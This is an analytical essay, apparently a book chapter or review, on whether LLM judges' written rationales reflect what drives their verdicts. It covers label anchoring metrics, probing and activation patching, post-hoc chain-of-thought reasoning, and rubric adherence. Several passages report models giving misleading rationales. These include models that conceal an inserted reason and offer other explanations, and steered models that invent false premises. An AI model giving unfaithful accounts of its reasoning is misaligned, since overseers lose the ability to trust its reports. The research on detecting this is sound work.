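$$\text{anchoring ratio} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{fav}})}{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{fav}}) + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{opp}}) + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{tie}}) + \varepsilon}$$

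The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio is informative for a judge that sometimes declares ties. For example, if the favoured summary gains 20 percentage points and ties gain 10, the ratio is 0.67.

If a judge never calls a tie, each verdict one summary gains is one the other loses, so only one of the three terms can be positive. The ratio is then close to 1 if verdicts moved towards the label and close to 0 otherwise, however small the movement. A judge that moved 5 verdicts in 1,000 would get about the same score as one that moved 490. The paper calls the plain judges' ratio of 1.00 under true labels "maximal anchoring", but the ratio shows only the direction of the shift.

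The paper also lists the size of each shift. For true labels, four of the five sizes match the counts exactly. Gemma-2-9B's listed shift of 50.9 points implies that it chose summary 1 491 times without labels, but the table of counts gives 540. Under uninformative labels, some of the listed shifts are impossible. Llama-3.1-8B is listed as moving 18 points towards summary 1 and 8.4 points towards summary 2, and Qwen2.5-7B as moving 27 points towards ties. Neither judge ever called a tie, so Llama-3.1-8B could not have moved towards both summaries, and Qwen2.5-7B could not have moved towards ties. These errors probably don't undermine the large shift under true labels, because the raw counts show it for all five judges.

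### How far the rationales moved

To compare two rationales, Tapwal and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between rationales $e$ and $e'$ is

$$\delta(e, e') = \frac{1 - \cos(e, e')}{2}$$

Explanation drift is this distance between the rationale with labels and the rationale without them, averaged over the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. The distance is 0 for identical rationales and 0.5 for rationales whose vectors are at right angles.

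The reported drift is about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges. Solving the formula for the cosine gives $1 - 2 \times 0.75 = -0.50$ and $1 - 2 \times 0.81 = -0.62$. When a judge compares the same two summaries twice and prefers the same one, the vectors for its two rationales would therefore have to point in largely opposite directions on average.

Text embeddings rarely behave like this, because embedding models crowd their vectors into a narrow region, so even unrelated texts usually get a large positive cosine (Tacheny, *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, 2026). In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same company earnings calls and justified their scores. The average cosine between the models' justifications ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, depending on what they were scoring, which corresponds to a drift of only 0.14 to 0.30.

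Human and model rationales do not differ that much either. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), among cases where a model's score and a human rater's differed by one point, the lowest cosine between their rationales was 0.24, or a drift of 0.38. These comparisons are rough, because cosines depend on the embedding model. Tacheny found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.76 (out of 1) with one model and 0.19 with another. *Faithful or Fabricated?* does not name its embedding model, but only a very unusual one would produce an average cosine of −0.5.

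The published figure may be a different quantity from the one in the formula. There are several candidates:

| What 0.75–0.81 might be | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The distance as defined | An average cosine of −0.50 to −0.62, which is implausible |
| The distance without dividing by 2 | An average cosine of 0.19 to 0.25, so the rationales had little in common |
| The share of rationales above a threshold | 75% to 81% of rationales changed by more than some unstated amount |
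| The cosine itself | A drift of about 0.10 to 0.13, so the rationales changed only a little |

The figure could plausibly be the share above a threshold, because the paper defines such a rate next to the average. But the paper gives no value for the threshold, and it describes the published figure as a distance. If the threshold were low, the rate could be 78% even if the rationales were mostly alike. The last possibility would reverse the paper's conclusion, and it fits best with the drift of 0.13 to 0.18 that the same judges had when the experimenters edited one of the summaries. It would be odd if changing a label altered the rationales four or five times as much as changing the text.

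Even a correct figure for the drift would need a baseline. The drift was in the same range for all the labels, including the uninformative ones, so any small change to the prompt might produce it. An experimenter could label the summaries "A" and "B", measure the resulting drift, and subtract it from the figure.

### Whether the wording followed the labels

A change in a rationale's wording is more worrying if it favours the same summary as the label does. Tapwal and colleagues test for this by comparing each rationale's embedding with those of two short descriptions, one for the favoured label and one for the other. A rationale scores 1 if it is closer to the first description, 0 if it is closer to the second, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both. They average these scores over the pairs with an unchanged verdict.

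Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43. Llama-3.1-8B had 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges had 0.00 to 0.10. The paper describes Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as showing the strongest alignment with the labels. But an average of 0.43 means that more than half of Mistral-7B's rationales were closer to the description of the *other* label. Taken literally, the scores mean that the three lowest judges' rationales were closer to the other label's description at least 90% of the time.

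The scoring method is more likely biased toward one of the two descriptions. Rationales about summaries might share more vocabulary with a description of extracted summaries than with a description of language models, in which case their scores would be near 0 regardless of the labels. Measuring the labels' effect would require scoring the rationales written without labels against the same two descriptions, and that comparison is missing. Mistral-7B's score of 0.43 would show a large effect if it had scored 0.10 without labels, but no effect if it had also scored 0.43 without them.

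Each verdict should also have its own baseline. A judge that chooses summary 1 will usually praise summary 1, so when the label favours summary 2, the judge's rationale would tend to go against the label even if the label had no influence.

For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the uninformative labels gave about the same alignment as the true and inverted ones. The paper presents this as a sign that these judges adapt their rationales to whatever cue they are given. The result is equally consistent with the alignment score measuring something unrelated to the labels.

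### Padded and more confident summaries

In another experiment, the cue was in the summary itself. One edit padded a summary with redundant text, and the other made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. Tapwal and colleagues expected the judges to reward length and call it detail, and to reward certainty and call it precision. These are the results for the plain judges:

| Measure | Padding | Confident tone |
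|---|---|---|
| Shift in verdicts towards the edited summary | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Anchoring ratio | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Explanation drift, verdict unchanged | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Rationales that match the cue | 30% to 55% | 48% to 67% |

Verdicts shift much less than they do under true labels. Unrelated changes to a prompt can also shift verdicts by a few points, and the paper has no comparison with a neutral rewrite.

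Judges that never call a tie would have anchoring ratios near 0 or 1, so they could not have produced the reported ratios. The judges may have called ties in this experiment, or the researchers may have averaged the ratio over several subsets of the data. The paper does not report the counts that would show which happened.

The drift values are believable, with average cosines of 0.64 to 0.74. But one of the texts changed, so the drift does not violate cue invariance, which applies only when the texts stay fixed.

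The last row of the table comes closest to what the experiment was designed to find, since a rationale that calls padding "detail" is misleading. But "detailed" and "precise" are ordinary compliments for a summary. Without knowing how often the same judges used such words for the unedited summaries, we can't rule out that the figures of 30% to 67% mostly reflect routine praise.

### A better test

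The paper acknowledges some of its limits. It covers only summarization, has no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and did not have people check the rationale measures. It also acknowledges that those measures depend on the scoring method and are useful only for relative comparisons. Repeated runs alone would not fix the problems with the drift and alignment figures, but the basic design is sound, and other studies have already used most of the missing controls.

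#### A baseline for changes in wording

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared the short reasons that chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral gave when scoring 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days. For each item, the researchers averaged a model's reasons from one set of runs, then ranked all the reasons from another set by similarity to that average. A ranking scores 1 if the reasons for the same item come above all the others. The score depends on the order of the similarities, not on the absolute cosine values.

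The average score was 0.92 to 0.95 when both sets came from the same model and 0.74 to 0.84 when they came from different models. The first range is the baseline because it measures how consistent an unchanged model's reasons are. Three embedding models and a simple comparison of word frequencies ranked the pairs of models in much the same order.

A test of judges could work the same way. The experimenter would try to match each rationale written with labels to the one written without labels for the same pair of summaries, choosing from the rationales written without labels for all the pairs. Matching two sets of runs without labels would give a baseline. If matching were much less reliable with labels than in the baseline, that would show that the labels had changed the rationales.

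In the same study, the chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, probably because the items were in a new order each day. An irrelevant change to the prompt can therefore affect the scores, and a baseline of exact repeats would not reveal that effect.

Low word overlap between a judge's justifications also needs a baseline when the verdict has changed. When Dutta and Moharir persuaded a judge to reverse its verdict, the old and new justifications had an average word overlap of only 0.23. They suggest that the new justifications are post-hoc rationalizations. But a judge that now prefers the other answer has to give different reasons, even if they are the real ones.

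#### Finding the words that a label adds

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, studied how labels change wording without deciding in advance what to look for. They had four language models write feedback on 600 school essays, and added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White". They compared each word's odds of appearing under the two labels, and kept the words whose odds differed by more than chance would explain. They also had feedback on the same essays with no label.

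The models praised students more, and gave them less substantive criticism, when the label mentioned race, language or disability. The models gave no verdicts, but the method would suit rationales. It would produce a list of words that judges use more often when a summary has the "LLM" label, and such a list is easier to interpret than closeness to a description. The experimenter should choose the words using half of the pairs and test them on the other half, because words chosen for their difference in frequency in one set of texts will always show a difference in that set.

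Tan and colleagues found that their word lists became fairly stable with about 300 essays per condition, so 1,000 pairs of summaries should be enough if most verdicts stay the same.

#### Which verdicts stayed the same

Looking only at unchanged verdicts creates another problem, because the labels affect which verdicts change. With true labels, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time, so its unchanged verdicts are the 550 pairs where it had already preferred summary 1. The analysis therefore excludes every rationale in favour of summary 2.

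Coppock (2019) describes a similar problem in an experiment on election officials, who answered 64.8% of e-mails from senders with Latino names and 70.5% of those from senders with non-Latino white names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but the two groups of officials who replied may have differed in other ways. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) point out in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting cases by something the experiment can affect distorts the estimate.

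The test of judges has an advantage over the e-mail experiment because each pair of summaries goes through every condition. An experimenter can compare rationales for the same pair, and the average is meaningful for the pairs it covers. Comparing averages between labels or between judges causes the distortion, because each average covers different pairs. It would help to report the number of unchanged verdicts and a separate result for the pairs whose verdict stayed the same under every label.

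#### Reading the reasons

Similarity scores can miss when two rationales treat the same fact in opposite ways. In one case from *Same Text, Different Numbers*, an OpenAI model gave a Best Buy earnings call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited management's comments on tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same comments but gave a score of 0.00, on the grounds that they did not indicate political risk. The two justifications still share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

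A label could have this effect on a judge without changing its verdict. For example, the judge might write that summary 1 wins "although it leaves out a date" when there are no labels, but that it wins "and sensibly leaves out a date" when summary 1 is labelled "LLM". The embeddings of these two rationales would probably be nearly identical. Recording each reason and the side it favours, as in the test proposed earlier for attacks, would show that the missing date changed from a point against summary 1 to a point for it.

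## Whether the verdict is settled before the rationale is written

Comparing rationales written with and without a label can show that the text changed, but not when the judge settled on its verdict. Even a rationale written before the verdict could justify one the model had in effect reached while reading the answers. Researchers look for such early verdicts in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. In several small models, they can use these numbers to predict the model's answer to some yes-or-no questions almost perfectly before it writes any reasoning. But most of this evidence comes from tasks other than judging, and written reasoning can still change the answer.

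### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine how likely each possible next token is.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. For example, they could record a judge's activations on 1,000 pairs of answers, just before it writes anything, and train a probe to predict the verdict. If the probe also predicts the verdicts on new pairs, the activations contain information about the coming verdict. But a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can read. A probe might detect which answer is longer even in a judge whose verdicts don't depend on length.

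Researchers test whether activations affect the output by changing them while the model runs. Patching copies activations from one run into another, steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them, and ablation removes part of them. If the verdict changes, those activations can influence it, but this does not show what produced the original verdict, because the change may be unlike anything that happens in normal use. For example, steering strongly enough towards the longer answer might flip a verdict that length had not affected.

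Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that information is present in the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its own verdict. Their experiments support the first two but leave the third open.

### A verdict that needs no rationale

Some judges answer only "yes" or "no", and their verdict depends on a very simple calculation. *AdvJudge-Zero* writes it as

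$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}} = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{No}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}})^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations after the last layer, just before the judge writes its first token. The model uses a fixed list of weights for each word, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{No}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}}$, to turn $\mathbf{h}$ into the scores $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$. The constant $b$ does not depend on the input. The verdict is "no" if $F$ is positive and "yes" if it is negative, so anything in the judged text that moves $F$ across zero flips the verdict. The first token settled the decision in all 2,200 cases the researchers checked, 1,200 of them under attack.

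No rationale plays any part in this, even if the judge explains itself afterwards.

Language models choose every token in much the same way, so the formula does not make rationales irrelevant in general. When a judge writes its rationale first, the calculation is just as simple, but the activations at the verdict also depend on the rationale.

### Preferences inside 50 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still has information about the right one. They studied 64 open-weight models on 14 existing datasets. The main comparison covers 50 judges and eight benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two answers, including Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. They used the other six datasets for experiments on rubric scoring, multilingual judging and the internal mechanism.

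Two probes read the judges' activations. The first learns to combine provisional verdicts from every layer, each produced by applying the model's own output step to that layer as if processing had stopped there. The second works on a compressed version of the activations. Both probes learn from human labels, and the judges' weights stay the same.

The largest gap appeared on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface.

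| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choose the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the provisional verdicts | 75.8% |
| Probe on the activations | 84.6% |
| Probe on the activations, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The judges scored below chance, and the probe on the activations did far better. Much of the probe's success could come from length, since choosing the shorter answer scores almost 80% on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe still reached 68.6%, so length does not explain all of its success.

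The advantage is much smaller elsewhere. Across the eight benchmarks, average accuracy was 57.7% for the verdict in a single order, 62.5% for the verdict averaged over both orders and 69.4% for the probe on the provisional verdicts. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts which answer people preferred, this probe was slightly worse than averaging the two orders.

The probes also learned to predict human preferences rather than the judge's verdicts. When a probe is right and the judge is wrong, the probe must be using information other than the verdict. This is good evidence that the verdict leaves out useful information, but it does not show when the verdict was settled. The judge may never have combined its activations the way the probe does.

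#### The layer at which a verdict can be flipped

A second experiment does concern the judge's own verdict. The experimenters run the judge on a pair of answers, then again with the answers swapped. They copy one layer's activations from the swapped run into the original run, at the position where the judge is about to give its verdict. The remaining layers then compute the verdict from the copied activations. They try this at ten depths, on 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The causal decision depth is the shallowest depth at which copying changes the verdict on more than half of the pairs.

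The median depth at which copying activations could change the verdict was 0.58 of the way through the network. A provisional verdict, read with the model's own output step, first matched the final one at a median depth of 0.91. In a judge with 40 layers, these depths are about layer 23 and layer 36. Copying worked at a shallower depth than reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0.

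These locations are approximate because they come from only ten depths and about ten pairs per judge. The method also copies everything at that position, so it doesn't show which property of the answers changed the verdict. It should work mainly when the two runs end in different letters. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same letter in both runs, so copying should leave its verdict unchanged.

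Decision depth refers to a position in the network's layers, and a model runs through all its layers for every token it writes. A decision depth of 0.58 therefore does not mean that the judge decided before writing the last 42% of its rationale, or before writing any of it. Testing whether it did would require comparing activations at different points in the text.

#### Biases that researchers can remove

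The study comes closest to showing what judges use in its work on biases. Ablating a small set of components linked to position reduced the preference for one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing something is better evidence of use than adding something from outside, because it shows that the judge's usual behaviour depended on what was removed. Removing the activations linked to length also eliminated the preference for longer answers, but did not improve agreement with people.

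In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for model components that contribute to a judgment in any format. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "no" when asked whether they were similar. They found components in the middle and later layers that were active in both formats. They then copied these components' activations from a prompt with a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a "no".

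In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced a positive answer at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 96.8% of cases when the model judged sentence similarity, but in only 0.7% when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to separate output stages that turn a shared judgment into a rating or a label. They acknowledge that in those cases the judgment itself might instead depend on the format.

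Neither study traced how a judge produces a written rationale, so it is unknown whether the components that settle the verdict also produce the stated reasons.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared a point in the text with what came after it. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a claim about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a short logic puzzle. Each model reasoned in writing before answering.

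The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Cox and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen "no" case. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also checked, for 50 correct answers per model and task, how often the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or misleading reasoning.

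| Task | Probe AUC before the reasoning | Changed with reasoning removed | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly. Its AUC on anachronisms was 0.996, although Qwen 2.5 3B was right only 78.8% of the time. A probe that tracked the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.79, so this one also predicted most of the model's mistakes.

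On the logic puzzles, however, the probes were much less reliable, and written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models apparently worked out more of the answer while writing.

The small effect of removing the reasoning shows only that the model could answer without it, though Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that the model had already formed its answer. The model still processes a few tokens after the ellipsis and could work out the answer there. On the logic puzzles, removing the reasoning changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, although the probe's AUC for that model was just 0.690.

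An early answer can still change. Misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probe could predict those answers before the reasoning. The models did not need the reasoning to answer, but they often followed it when it contradicted their initial answer.

#### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the early signal can affect the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models. They calculated the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers, and took the difference, $\mathbf{w}$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ at one layer, for every token $t$ after the prompt:

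$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, the researchers added changes of the same size in random directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. These also flipped answers, often up to about half of them, as expected if a large disturbance reduces the model to guessing. Steering along $\mathbf{w}$ flipped more answers, especially in the larger models.

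The reasoning that led to the wrong answers went wrong in two ways. Sometimes it contained a false premise that supported the answer. For example, a model steered towards calling a sports claim plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same claim implausible.

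In a sample of 200 outputs that GPT-5-mini classified, 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 had both faults. GPT-5-mini classified the other five as sound, although their answers were wrong. The large share with both faults suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

The experiment cannot show that the early state caused the final answer, because the steering continued through the answer tokens and might have pushed the model directly towards writing "yes". In the Messi example, the steering could also have changed the premise, which could then have produced the answer. Steering only before the reasoning starts, or stopping just before the answer, would help separate these explanations.

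#### What carries over to judges

Deciding whether a sentence is plausible or an action is acceptable is similar to scoring a single text. A judge might therefore settle on a verdict early when it can assess an answer quickly, for instance by its tone, and later when it has to check a calculation. Comparing two long answers may also take more work than any of the study's four tasks. The study does not test either possibility, and its models are far smaller than the leading judges of late 2026.

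Judges show both faults. The letter that credited Jonas Becker with experience in Python had a false premise, and when a rationale praises B and then chooses A, its conclusion does not follow. Both faults are useful warning signs of post-hoc rationalization, but their absence is little evidence against it. A judge that settles early on the right verdict can usually find true reasons for it, so its rationale would look like sound reasoning.

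Reasoning models may also behave differently. For gpt-oss-20B, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than the control did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of their answers in the reasoning trace.

### Verdicts that settle partway through

Some other reasoning models do show early signs of a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would use an external tool. In some cases, the probes could predict the decision before the first token of the reasoning trace. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it.

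In other cases, the answer settles during the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each step of a trace. Typically, the model made tentative guesses and then changed sharply, often within one step, to a stable answer, whose probability the later steps left unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The steps before the change can therefore be genuine working. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) similarly reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, probes could detect the answer well before the text presented it as final.

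One study found that LLM judges' verdicts were fixed by the time the judges wrote them. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined models that check claims against evidence and can answer "conflicting" when the evidence points both ways. In one run with 279 responses, the prompt required written reasoning before the verdict. When the model then gave its verdict, the word it chose had a median probability of 1.000, and never below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the right label was "conflicting" but the model picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

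Xu concludes that the verdict merely copies a commitment already made in the reasoning. That seems right, and it shows that the verdict's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was. But it doesn't show where in the reasoning the commitment arose, or whether the model had it from the start.

In another condition of the same study, the judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding, but the evidence they listed did not always determine the verdict. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side, its own list included evidence for the other side. The figure was 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. These errors are defined by the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently checked for this category, and a judge may sometimes have had good reason to discount the opposing evidence.

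Writing the reasoning first still appears to help judges. When Feng and colleagues told their judges to skip the explanation that normally came before the verdict, the verdicts became less consistent on both easy and hard pairs. If every verdict were fixed before the explanation began, skipping it should have made little difference.

### When inserted reasoning changes the answer

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning traces influence a model's answers by writing part of the trace themselves. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that almost always appeared in the answers, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

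The researchers then inserted an instruction to leave the item out, along with a reason, into the model's trace. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. In the extreme version, it was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The model continued from the inserted text as if it had written it. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and counted a disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

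| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Explanations that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an insertion, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists. The traces therefore had a large effect on the answers, but the later explanations usually gave other reasons, for example that the list was meant to cover a range of fields.

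Some of the low disclosure rates may partly reflect how the researchers counted. The paper says they asked the question only when the item was missing, but it reports answers for all 30,000 altered runs. If the rates cover every run, they include lists that still contained the item, where there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left out the item in only 56.4% of runs with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from those runs, the rate among them would be 63% instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%, so that finding would hardly change.

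Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. They also report that Qwen3-8B's activations during the explanations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, by as much as 0.56 for some items. This is evidence that something related to sycophancy was present, but does not show that it caused the false explanations. The models may instead have produced the kind of answer people usually give when someone asks why Einstein is missing from a list.

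The inserted text was also more like a command than an argument. The result shows that a trace can control an answer, but not that the reasons a model writes on its own usually do. None of the tasks involved judging. An equivalent test of a judge would be to insert a reason for preferring B into the trace, check whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions that reason.

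### How a trace can matter and still be incomplete

Finding that a trace influences the verdict does not make it a full account of the verdict. Suppose that a judge chooses A whenever the following sum is positive and B whenever it is negative. The numbers are invented:

$$\underbrace{1.0}_{\text{A comes first}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{reason in the trace}} - \underbrace{2.0}_{\text{strengths of B}} = 0.5$$

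The judge chooses A, and the only reason in the trace is that A gives clearer instructions. If an experimenter deletes that reason, the sum falls to −1.0 and the judge chooses B, so the trace affected the verdict. If the experimenter keeps the trace but moves A to second place, the first term becomes −1.0, the sum becomes −1.5, and the judge again chooses B. The order therefore also affected the verdict, even though it doesn't appear in the trace.

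A trace can be incomplete even if it determines the verdict entirely. When GPT-4 compared the two answers on Japanese etiquette, it wrote its reasons first, and it praised whichever answer came first. It may have then based its verdict entirely on those reasons, in which case the order affected the verdict only by affecting which reasons it wrote. Editing the reasons would then show that they controlled the verdict, even though a reader couldn't tell from them that the order had any effect.

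An experimenter can separate these two routes by changing a cue while keeping the trace exactly the same. Suppose a judge prefers an answer labelled 2025 to the same answer labelled 1950, and its trace does not mention dates. The experimenter swaps the dates, inserts the trace from the original run and has the judge give a verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the dates probably acted through the reasons in the trace. If it changes, the dates also affected the verdict directly, which no edit to the trace would have revealed.

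## Making the verdict follow stated criteria and recorded evidence

A judge's reasoning can leave out something that affected its verdict. Evaluators can try to prevent this by fixing the criteria in advance, having the judge score each one separately, and requiring the verdict to follow from those scores, but judges do not always comply. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges' scores on separate criteria with their overall verdicts. For one judge, these scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the verdicts.

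### Do the criterion scores predict the verdict?

The judges compared pairs of answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard Auto, with one answer in each pair coming from a fixed baseline model. They rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justified each rating, and then reached an overall verdict. The five ratings and the verdict all used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

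Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion scores can explain. Let $o_i$ be the overall verdict in comparison $i$, and $f_{ij}$ the score on criterion $j$. Feuer and colleagues fit a regression with one weight $\beta_j$ per criterion and then measure how well it predicts the verdicts:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

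Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict, $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combines its criteria nonlinearly. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values. The second version raised $R^2$ by only 0.02 to 0.04.

In this invented example, a judge rates four pairs on two criteria:

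| Correctness | Style | Overall verdict | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The best-fitting formula is −1.5 + correctness + 0.5 × style. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The verdicts average 3, and their squared distances from 3 add up to 6. Schematic adherence is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

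The real judges mostly scored lower:

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

#### Other reasons for a low value

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their rubric. But a judge could have low adherence either because it uses a hidden criterion, such as length, or because its ratings are noisy. Repeat runs would help to tell these apart, because noise changes from run to run while a hidden criterion shifts ratings in the same direction each time.

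A narrow range of scores also lowers adherence. Suppose differences on the criteria contribute 0.75 to the variance of the verdicts and random error contributes 0.25, which gives an adherence of 0.75. If the same judge scores only answers of similar quality, the criteria might contribute just 0.05. Adherence then falls to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, although the judge hasn't changed. A narrow range of answer quality can't fully explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which judged the same set of models, but DeepSeek may have used less of the scale.

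Another problem is that the judge is prompted to consider how much each criterion matters for the particular task. A judge might decide mathematics questions on correctness alone and stories on style alone. An answer that scores 4 on correctness and 2 on style would then get a 4 if it is a proof and a 2 if it is a story. An answer with the opposite scores would get a 2 as a proof and a 4 as a story. A regression over all four cases predicts 3 every time, so adherence is zero even though the judge did exactly what the prompt required. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for each cluster of similar questions, but their table of results uses one set of weights throughout.

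Some of the variation may come from the software that reads the judge's output. When it could not find a rating, it recorded a tie. This happened with about 13% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings and 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's on the same set of models. A default tie may not match the judge's other ratings, which would weaken the relationship between them. Failures at this rate probably explain only a small part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.10.

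#### High values can mislead too

A judge could form an overall impression first and then give every criterion the same score. Its adherence would be 1, even though the criteria played no part in the verdict. The judges in this study scored in a similar way, with a rank correlation above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Correctness and style are unlikely to be that closely correlated in real answers.

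How closely a judge appears to follow its criteria depends on whether one measures its individual verdicts or the ratings built from them. Once the benchmark had combined GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a single rating for each model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judge's uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of questions also cancels random error, so one would expect this increase if much of the unexplained variation was noise. However, the ratings covered only about a dozen models. If each model counts as one data point, a regression with five criteria would fit well almost regardless of how the judge behaved.

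### Reversing the numbers in a rubric

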